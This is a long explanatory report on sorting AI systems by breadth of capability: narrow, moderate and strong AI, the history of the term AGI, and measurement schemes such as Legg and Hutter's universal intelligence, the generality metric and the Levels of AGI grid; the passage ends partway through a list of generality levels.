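# Narrow, moderate and strong AI: sorting systems by the breadth of what they can do

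## What do weak, moderate and strong AI mean?

The labels weak, moderate and strong sort AI systems by how much of human cognition they cover. A weak system, which most writers now call narrow, handles one task or a few related tasks. The usual example is a chess engine. A good one beats every human player but can do nothing except play chess. A moderate system is competent at many kinds of task but still lacks a large part of what human minds can do. General-purpose chatbots fit here, since they can discuss almost any subject, draft letters and find bugs in code, although some people would put the newest ones higher. A strong system has most human cognitive capacities at about human level.

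"Narrow" and "strong" AI are old terms, each with more than one meaning. "Moderate" AI has no settled meaning, and writers who want a middle category define its limits differently and mostly call it something else.

A cognitive capacity is an ability that many tasks draw on, such as reasoning, memory or planning. Strong AI is defined by how many capacities a system has, and narrow AI by how many tasks it can do, because a long list of tasks can make a system look broader than it is when all of them may draw on the same few capacities. A chatbot could summarise a contract, translate a poem and draft a complaint well without being able to retain anything from one conversation to the next. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern when they scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten areas of human cognition. The model earned full marks for mathematics and for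 reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

### Breadth and depth

How many kinds of task or capacity a system covers is its breadth, or generality. How well it does within any one of them is its depth, or performance. Breadth and depth can vary independently, and it is easy to mistake one for the other, since a machine that does something astonishing looks as if it must be able to do a great deal else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), gives a neat pair of counterexamples. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general and could barely put a sentence together. With two more cases the pair becomes a grid:

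| | Poor | Excellent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess program that makes legal moves and loses to beginners | A pocket calculator; a championship chess engine |
| **Broad** | The first large language models | A well-educated adult; any strong AI |

The grid is a simplification because breadth and depth both come in degrees, and a real system is usually deep in some areas and shallow in others, so it has no single position. But the grid does show that strong AI needs both. Hendrycks and colleagues include both in their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for strong AI. They define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from the AI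 company Google DeepMind, also look for systems that are both highly general and highly capable.

Some people don't think AGI requires depth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", and had already argued in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig that the language models of the time qualified. That claim is reasonable if breadth alone is enough, since such a model can attempt almost any question put to it in words, but the same model falls short if depth is also required. More testing of the 2023 models wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree on everything those models did and still disagree about what "AGI" means.

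No system can solve every possible problem, so even the broadest AI would have limits, as people do. Pennachin and Goertzel point out in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that human intelligence is itself rather specialised. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, presumably because evolution adapted them to social life rather than statistics. Defining strong AI as the ability to solve any problem would therefore set a standard that humans, the model for strong AI, don't meet. Defining it by the capacities people actually have avoids this, but makes human ability the standard for judging every system.

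### Searle's weak AI and strong AI

Before "weak" and "strong" were used to describe the breadth of what an AI system can do, the philosopher John Searle used them to separate two views about what a computer program can be. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist with a theory of how people follow stories can write the theory as a program, run it, and check whether it gives the answers people give. Strong AI is the view that the appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program is itself the explanation of how humans understand them. Searle did not object to weak AI and wrote the paper to argue against strong AI.

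The attack is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. He gets so good at this that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

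Many critics think Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system and still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records a rejoinder from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block. They argue that memorising the rules would not turn Searle into the system but would produce something more like two persons in one head, and that we could conclude nothing about the other person from the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese. The dispute remains unresolved after more than four decades.

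Systems can be sorted by breadth without deciding whether they have minds. Searle used "strong AI" and "weak AI" to name rival theses about programs and minds. Later writers instead used the terms for kinds of machine, sorted by range of ability. For instance, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes weak AI as intelligence narrower than human intelligence, and strong AI as intelligence closer to the human kind in flexibility or generality.

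A system could be strong in one of these senses and not in the other. The program Searle criticized, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this type would answer that he did not, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it contains information about what normally happens in restaurants. It could answer a few questions about such events and do very little else, so it was about as narrow as a chess engine. Yet its admirers claimed that it literally understood the stories. If they were right, it was strong in Searle's sense despite being narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a less peculiar possibility, a robot with the consciousness, beliefs and desires of a dog but no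 grasp of language.

In the opposite case, engineers build a machine that reasons, plans, learns and remembers as well as an educated adult on every test anyone can devise. If Searle is right about programs, this machine would be strong by breadth but would have no mind. Searle was explicit that a program's range makes no difference to his argument, which he meant to cover "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", meaning any computer program that imitates the mind.

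The working definition of strong AI is based on performance, so someone who accepts it can hold any view about machine consciousness. It follows the framework of Burnell and colleagues, which concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. One might object that understanding is itself a human cognitive capacity, and that a machine without it can't have the full set. This objection works only if having a capacity requires more than being able to do what people do with it, a requirement that Burnell and colleagues do not impose.

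### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud described AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and reason with general knowledge. It could be used in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He added that such systems would not have to be "conscious", so the first definition of AGI already separated range of ability from the question that occupied Searle.

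When Burnell and colleagues quote this definition, they leave out the words "industrial or military". This makes Gubrud seem to be describing general cognition, when his full definition describes a replacement for the workforce and the army. People still define AGI in both ways, by the jobs it could do and by the mental abilities it would have.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the field got its name from somebody else. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that he thought this too provocative, "since after all, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial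 General Intelligence", which Goertzel thought a little flat but better than the other suggestions. Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates it to "2002 or so" and says that he too learned of Gubrud only years later. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) could therefore describe the body of work as nameless in *Artificial general intelligence* and write that "in this book we christen it".

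The book's opening chapter contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for a single specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI would solve many complex problems in many domains. It would also control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Here Pennachin and Goertzel return to Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind, since a program could presumably solve the problems without the worries. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues include such a requirement.

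The pairing of "narrow" with "strong" comes mainly from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel (2007) believed that he had picked up "narrow AI" from Kurzweil. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quotes the definitions from an essay Kurzweil published in *Forbes* that August. Narrow AI "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and Kurzweil's examples include routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease and landing aeroplanes. Strong AI is "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence", which also appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). Both definitions are stricter than the ones given at the start. Kurzweil's narrow AI has to be at least as good as a person, so the chess program that loses to beginners would not count. His strong AI needs "the full range" of human intelligence, which is more than "most".

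Goertzel disliked the term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him needlessly rude to the people who build specialised systems, since IBM's Deep Blue "is a rather strong chess player". Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for Searle's thesis. (Goertzel slightly misstates that thesis as the idea that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it had one, which is closer to Alan Turing's position. Searle's thesis was about whether a program is sufficient for a mind, regardless of what an observer might infer from the behaviour.) Goertzel was not entirely happy with "AGI" either, because no real system is ever completely general, though some are more general than others.

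### Strong AI, AGI and human-level AI

Writers today often use "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing, and much of the time this causes no problems. The differences matter when someone has to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

The term "human-level AI" is ambiguous. The EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes two readings. A system might have to reach human level in each of the capacities that make up human intelligence, or only in the aggregate, so that strength in one capacity makes up for weakness in another. On the aggregate reading, a machine with superhuman mathematical ability and almost no memory could qualify. The page acknowledges that it is unclear how to weigh one capacity against another, which seems a serious difficulty for this reading. Strong AI as defined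 here avoids the difficulty by considering each capacity separately, so mathematical ability cannot make up for a missing memory. A system could still lack a few capacities and qualify, because the definition requires most of them, not all.

"AGI" often carries an extra condition. The EA Forum describes an AGI as having high ability in many domains and also being able to generalise across them. A thousand narrow programs behind a single menu, one for chess, one for tax returns and so on, would cover many domains but could not solve a problem that none of their programmers had foreseen. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition from the Goertzel and Pennachin book that excludes such a package by requiring that a system learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. Strong AI excludes it a little less directly, since human capacities include learning and reasoning about unfamiliar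 problems.

Some definitions are based on jobs instead. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence", which the EA Forum explains as AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", because no single educated adult can do most professions. Gubrud's definition, which mentions mines and battle plans, is closer to Müller and Bostrom's.

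The meaning of "AGI" has also drifted upwards. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is AI well beyond the human level, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. So when OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, readers will have understood the claim in different ways. The EA Forum calls "strong AI" "multiply ambiguous" and lists superintelligence among its meanings, while List sets the bar low. He counts chess computers and route planners as weak AI, says today's chatbots show that strong AI is "increasingly becoming a reality", and treats AGI as a further step that the industry has yet to take. List's example of strong AI, the chatbot, is the example of moderate AI given above, but he and someone who calls it moderate may agree on everything it can do.

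This report uses "narrow" instead of "weak" for systems that do one task or a small family of tasks. "Moderate" systems are competent across many kinds of task but lack a large part of human cognitive capacities. "Strong AI" means a system with most of those capacities at about human level, whether or not it is conscious. The report uses "AGI" where the source under discussion does, and always uses "Searle's strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

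## Why sort AI by breadth rather than technique, and how is breadth measured?

The technique behind an AI system matters to anyone who has to build or repair it, but it is a poor guide to how much the system can do. Engineers often sort systems by technique, distinguishing programs that follow hand-written logical rules, programs that search through possible moves or routes, and neural networks, which adjust many internal numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples.

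One technique can produce both broad and narrow systems. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 as products of the same approach, training a very large neural network on a very large amount of data. GPT-3 wrote essays, code and love letters, while AlphaFold 2 only predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Different techniques can also produce equally narrow systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by search, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go by combining search with neural networks, but neither could do much besides play its game.

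A finer classification of techniques would separate GPT-3 from AlphaFold 2, because the two systems differ in their details. But nobody would know which details to include without first checking what each system could do, so the classification would still depend on breadth.

Techniques also go out of fashion. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that early AI researchers mostly pictured intelligence as a set of fixed routines plus a store of facts, and that AI textbooks often left out learning until the mid-1980s. If one of those researchers had defined strong AI by technique, the definition would probably have required logical rules and a database, which would have excluded today's chatbots. Gubrud's 1997 definition has a milder form of this problem because it requires AI to rival the human brain in "complexity and speed". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023),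 in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", object that language models perform well without learning as humans do, so brain-like processes do not seem to be necessary. They want definitions of AGI to concern capabilities, not processes. List likewise recommends defining AI in general by the capacities a system achieves, while acknowledging that the technology is important.

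### Does technique decide what a system can learn?

A good objection to sorting AI by breadth rather than technique is that two systems might do equally well on current tasks even though only one could learn new ones. If this is because of their techniques, a classification that ignores technique will group the two together and miss the most important difference between them.

Chollet illustrates the objection with chess. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a good deal about the rest of that person's mind, because nobody is born knowing chess and the abilities needed to learn it are useful for much else. The inference fails for machines because developers can give them skill at a task by building in knowledge of it, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice. As an example of practice, Chollet imagines a program that is little more than a table of a huge number of situations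 from a video game, each with a suitable action. When the program meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and copies the action. With enough entries, it would master any game for which its developers could generate unlimited data, but it would be no better prepared for the next game.

OpenAI Five, a real system, had some of the same weakness. It learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

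Chollet concludes that skill and intelligence are different. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from what it practised on (their generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which performs the task. By this analysis, Deep Blue is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged to the engineers at IBM.

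Chollet also grades systems by how far they can go beyond their preparation. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game does not generalise at all, because it never meets a situation it hasn't covered. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally, to new cases of a familiar task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, across a whole area of activity. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet credited only humans and possibly some other species with it. In 2019 he thought neural networks had achieved local generalisation, though he allowed that methods derived from them might do better.

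Bennett ties the objection more closely to particular techniques. He defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and an AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett divides the available techniques into search and approximation. Search builds a solution within fixed rules, like a route planner that tries one combination of turns after another. It is precise, but takes a lot of computation when there are many possibilities. Approximation, which neural networks use, fits a model to data. It handles noise well but needs an enormous number of examples. Bennett infers that large approximators such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will", because there are, by definition,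 few examples of anything novel.

Chollet's low grade for neural networks looks out of date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It is hard to see how a lookup table could do that. Bennett's prediction is harder to judge because he counts models that reason step by step as hybrids of approximation and a more structured process, so their successes do not refute a claim about pure approximators. The leading systems were already moving away from pure approximation when he wrote, which is a reason not to define lasting categories by technique.

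The objection does not require us to classify systems by how they work. If a technique prevents a system from extending its abilities, the system will fail when somebody gives it a new kind of task, and a tester can observe the failure without knowing its cause. Learning can go on the list of abilities to test. Burnell and colleagues include it among their ten, and Morris and colleagues expect a general system to be able to learn new skills. Chollet himself proposed a better test, made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, doubts that our sprawling idea of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that skill acquisition of this kind is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, and it supports treating learning as one capacity among several.

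However, a test of learning is fair only if the tester knows what knowledge the system started with. Chollet says that a system with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take the test, since it would have an unfair advantage. Testers can therefore ignore how a system works, but they need to know what its developers put into it, and developers don't always tell them. Learning is also one of the areas in which existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, leave large gaps, according to Burnell and colleagues.

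### Why counting tasks is not enough

An invented example shows why we can't measure a system's breadth by counting how many things it can do, although that is the natural method.

A test covers ten domains, such as law, cookery and geometry. Each domain has five tasks, arranged in steps from the easiest to the hardest. System A solves all five steps in four domains and nothing in the other six. System B solves the two easiest steps in all ten domains and nothing harder. Both solve 20 of the 50 tasks. The number of domains in which each one counts as competent depends on the step it has to reach:

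| Step required | Domains covered by A | Domains covered by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

B is broader if the required level is step two, but A is broader if it is step three. Breadth can be measured only once someone sets that level, and two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is broad may just have different levels in mind, perhaps a beginner's and a professional's.

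Bennett avoids the problem by leaving such a pair unranked. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. Neither A nor B meets that condition. This is safe, but it would leave many real systems unranked, since most can do something their rivals can't.

The count also depends on how the tester divides up the domains. If another tester splits each of A's four domains into three narrower ones and leaves the other six alone, A goes from covering 4 of 10 domains to covering 12 of 18, a majority, even though its abilities haven't changed.

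### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid having to choose domains by including every task that a computer could set. They start from an informal definition, condensed from dozens of others, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The agent's universal intelligence is:

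Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it.
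- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

The environments have to be weighted, since there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

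The measure sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does badly at everything else, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter argue that it would rank below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because this learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. The formula also has no term for technique, so any agent that can receive information and act on it has a score, however it works internally.

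This approach would probably favour B in the invented example. If harder tasks are also more complex, and a task's weight halves with each step from 1/2 for the easiest to 1/32 for the hardest, then A scores 3.875 and B scores 7.5. The assumption about complexity matters because a complex task can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

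*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes the criticism that the formula gives the simplest problems a very high weight. This is a problem for anyone interested in strong AI, because most of what an educated adult does, from running a shop to bringing up a child, takes place in surroundings that would need a very long program to describe, so the formula would give them little weight.

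Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that produces the right description, which requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this and insist that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though we can check a sequence for only a limited number of patterns in practice. They suggest estimating a score by generating environments at random and trying the agent in each. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts such an estimate, on the grounds that the original definition is only theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

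Even with unlimited computing power, the weights would depend on the choice of "reference machine", because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but each extra bit halves the weight, so the effect can be large. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the right choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment. Deep Blue would score very highly on a reference machine built around chess. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution. Bennett objects more fundamentally that it is pointless to make claims about intelligence based on software alone, because a program's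 success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world in which the result is judged.

Universal intelligence is also not tied to human beings. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score, and they wonder whether some learning programs might do about as well, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. This neutrality is an advantage in a general theory of intelligence but a serious drawback for sorting systems by how much of human cognition they cover, because an agent could outscore every human and still lack most human capacities.

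Like Pennachin and Goertzel, Chollet regards human intelligence as specialised, so he rejects a single absolute scale. He thinks a measure has to begin with a chosen range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can meaningfully assess for now.

### The generality metric

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) try to assign separate numbers to breadth and depth. They first order tasks by difficulty. For each difficulty level h, ψ(h) is the system's average success on tasks at that level, from 0 to 1. Plotting ψ(h) against h gives a curve that usually falls as tasks get harder.

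The system's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its generality depends on the shape of the curve. A perfectly general system, in their sense, solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve is flat and then drops like a step. To measure how far a system departs from this ideal, they multiply success at each level by the difficulty of that level, add up the results, and use the total, M, to calculate the spread, S. Generality, Γ, is 1 divided by the spread:

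M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

For a perfect step, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. A system that fails some easy tasks and solves harder ones instead has a larger M for the same capability, so its generality is lower. Since infinity is awkward to work with, the paper also gives a normalised version, which runs from −1 for a system that solves only the hardest tasks, through 0 for one that succeeds equally often at every difficulty, to +1 for a perfect step.

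The formulas can be applied to the invented example if each step counts as one unit of difficulty. System A solves 40% of the tasks at every step, so its capability is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Its M is 5, its spread is √6, or about 2.45, and its generality is about 0.41, which normalises to 0. System B solves everything in the first two steps and nothing afterwards. Its capability is also 2, but its M is 2, its spread is zero and its normalised generality is +1, the maximum.

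This metric still uses a bar, in effect the highest level each system reaches, because it measures how complete the system's success is up to that level. B can count as general by this metric and still be of no use to someone who needs work done at step three.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deliberately left a list of domains out of their formulas. They describe two agents with the same average score over six groups of tasks. The first gets something right in every group, so it appears more general. Sorting the individual tasks by difficulty makes the second appear more general, because it does consistently well until the tasks get harder. The first is unreliable even on easy tasks because it fails every problem of one particular kind. A gap in a system's abilities can thus show up as failures on easy tasks, even if nobody has thought of the missing ability as a separate domain.

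The same thing happened with real systems in a test that asked for the missing letters in a series. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the human participants. They solved some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they were built for, but missed simple ones that followed a different kind.

The metric doesn't account for abilities that the test leaves out, though. In one of the paper's experiments, 496 people solved mazes, with an average normalised generality of 0.31. In another, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into species, and their average was 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how the researchers measured difficulty. The programs scored higher because they were more regular in passing the easy cases and failing the hard ones, but all the cases were irises, so the scores don't show that the programs are broader than people.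 A high score is evidence of breadth only if the tasks cover many kinds of ability, so whoever chooses the tasks still has to choose the domains, which the formulas leave out.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues set the bar openly. Their grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They filled in the examples in 2023:

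| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Not yet achieved |
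| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 ratings, which are now a historical record. The pocket calculator, Musser's example of a superhuman narrow machine, does not count as AI here.

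A system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated these systems "Emerging AGI" overall. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

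"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is reasonable, but it makes the same level mean very different things for different tasks. Many people can write English, some of them not very well, while the people who can prove theorems in advanced geometry are a small and highly selected group, so reaching their 50th percentile is much harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, praises the grid for making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It adds that there is no established procedure for revising the levels.

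Performance can also depend on the user. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. They added that it might be only competent in practice, since most users found it too hard to write the instructions that produced its best work.

The columns are a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be larger or smaller. They say that physical skills would increase a system's generality, though they don't require such skills. Yet every system in the grid must be either narrow or general. If step two of the invented test stands for the emerging level and step five for the exceptional level, system B fits the grid easily as an Emerging AGI. System A fails most of the domains, so it can't be general, but it doesn't fit the narrow column well either,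 because four entire domains are hardly one clearly scoped set of tasks.

Chollet had already argued that general intelligence is a spectrum, not "a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks", and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of degree. Later writers have added intermediate positions. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "Broad" column between the original two, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a five-level generality scale.

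Even with more columns, the grid could not measure how general a system is, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system has to master, what proportion of them it must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people are not consistently good at everything either. They do not propose a specific test, but recommend using one to which testers keep adding new tasks, and would treat a system that passes the great majority, including the new ones, as general for practical purposes. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. But the grid does not specify how many such failures a general system may have.

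## What lies between narrow and strong AI?

"Moderate AI" has no agreed definition, and most of the candidates go by other names, such as "weak AGI" or "general-purpose AI". They are easiest to compare by their lower edge, which is what a system must do to stop being narrow, and their upper edge, which is what it must do to count as strong.

### A middle category defined by aim

One use of "moderate AI" has no boundaries of this kind. Marr (2021), in *The Key Definitions Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) That Explain Its Importance*, sorts investment in AI by what the investors want. Some want systems that think exactly as humans do (which Marr calls strong AI), some want systems that work, whether or not anyone has figured out how humans reason (weak AI), and the rest use human reasoning "as a model but not necessarily the end goal". Marr doesn't name the third group. Chassang, Thomsen and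 colleagues (2021) quote this list in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and add that we can consider the third group "moderate AI".

This category depends on what developers want rather than on the breadth of what a system can do. Marr thinks most of the big companies' work belongs in it, and mentions Amazon, which uses machine learning to speed up its deliveries, among other things. A program that only plans deliveries could therefore be moderate by aim and narrow by breadth. A chatbot whose makers had no interest in human reasoning would be weak by aim, however many subjects it could discuss. Two identical programs could even fall into different categories if their developers had different aims.

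Chassang and colleagues recognize this problem and decline to use intentions as a main criterion, because they reveal little about the technology. They would still consider intentions when weighing a product's risks and benefits, and they think intentions could matter in court if a company had made misleading claims.

### "Moderate" as a scenario

"Moderate" does refer to breadth in a survey by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, which the journal *Futures* published in 2023. They asked people who work on AI and its risks to rate the likelihood and impact of various conditions that might hold in the future. Four of the conditions concern capability and generality:

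- **Low:** AI stays about as capable and general as it already is.
- **Moderate:** AI grows more powerful and can generalise across several kinds of cognitive task in "a range of fields", and society struggles to keep up.
- **AI ecology:** many interacting systems reach or pass human level across multiple domains.
- **AGI:** a system is as capable and general as humans in all domains.

"Low" means the AI of the day, so the lower edge of "moderate" is wherever AI stood when people answered the survey, which was before the release of ChatGPT. In a new survey, the same words would describe much more advanced systems. The upper edge is very high because AGI has to match humans in every domain. A system with four-fifths of human cognitive capacities would not be AGI, although it would meet the working definition of strong AI, which requires only most of them.

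The moderate condition also includes a reaction from society, so it describes a state of the world more than a type of machine. Respondents gave it an average likelihood of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for AGI. The figures add up to more than 1 because respondents rated each condition separately.

### Two graded scales

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by a physicist who opposes building AGI, divides the middle into finer categories. The broadest is "general-purpose AI", which can adapt to various tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. Aguirre calls such a system weak AGI if it performs at the level of an average human, and sometimes better. His examples from March 2025 are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Partial AGI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3, with tools,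 might qualify in mathematics, programming and some sciences. Full AGI, of which he had no examples, learns efficiently and performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond without supervision.

A system can cross the lower edge of this scheme by doing things it was not trained for, even badly. The upper edge is full AGI, which Aguirre says no human has and compares to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Strong AI by the working definition would therefore count only as weak or partial AGI. Someone who thinks strong AI has arrived may not disagree with someone who thinks full AGI, in Aguirre's sense, has not.

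Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* is about breadth alone, at least in intention. Above a zero level for systems that can't perform any task, it has five levels:

- **G.1, single speciality:** the agent masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
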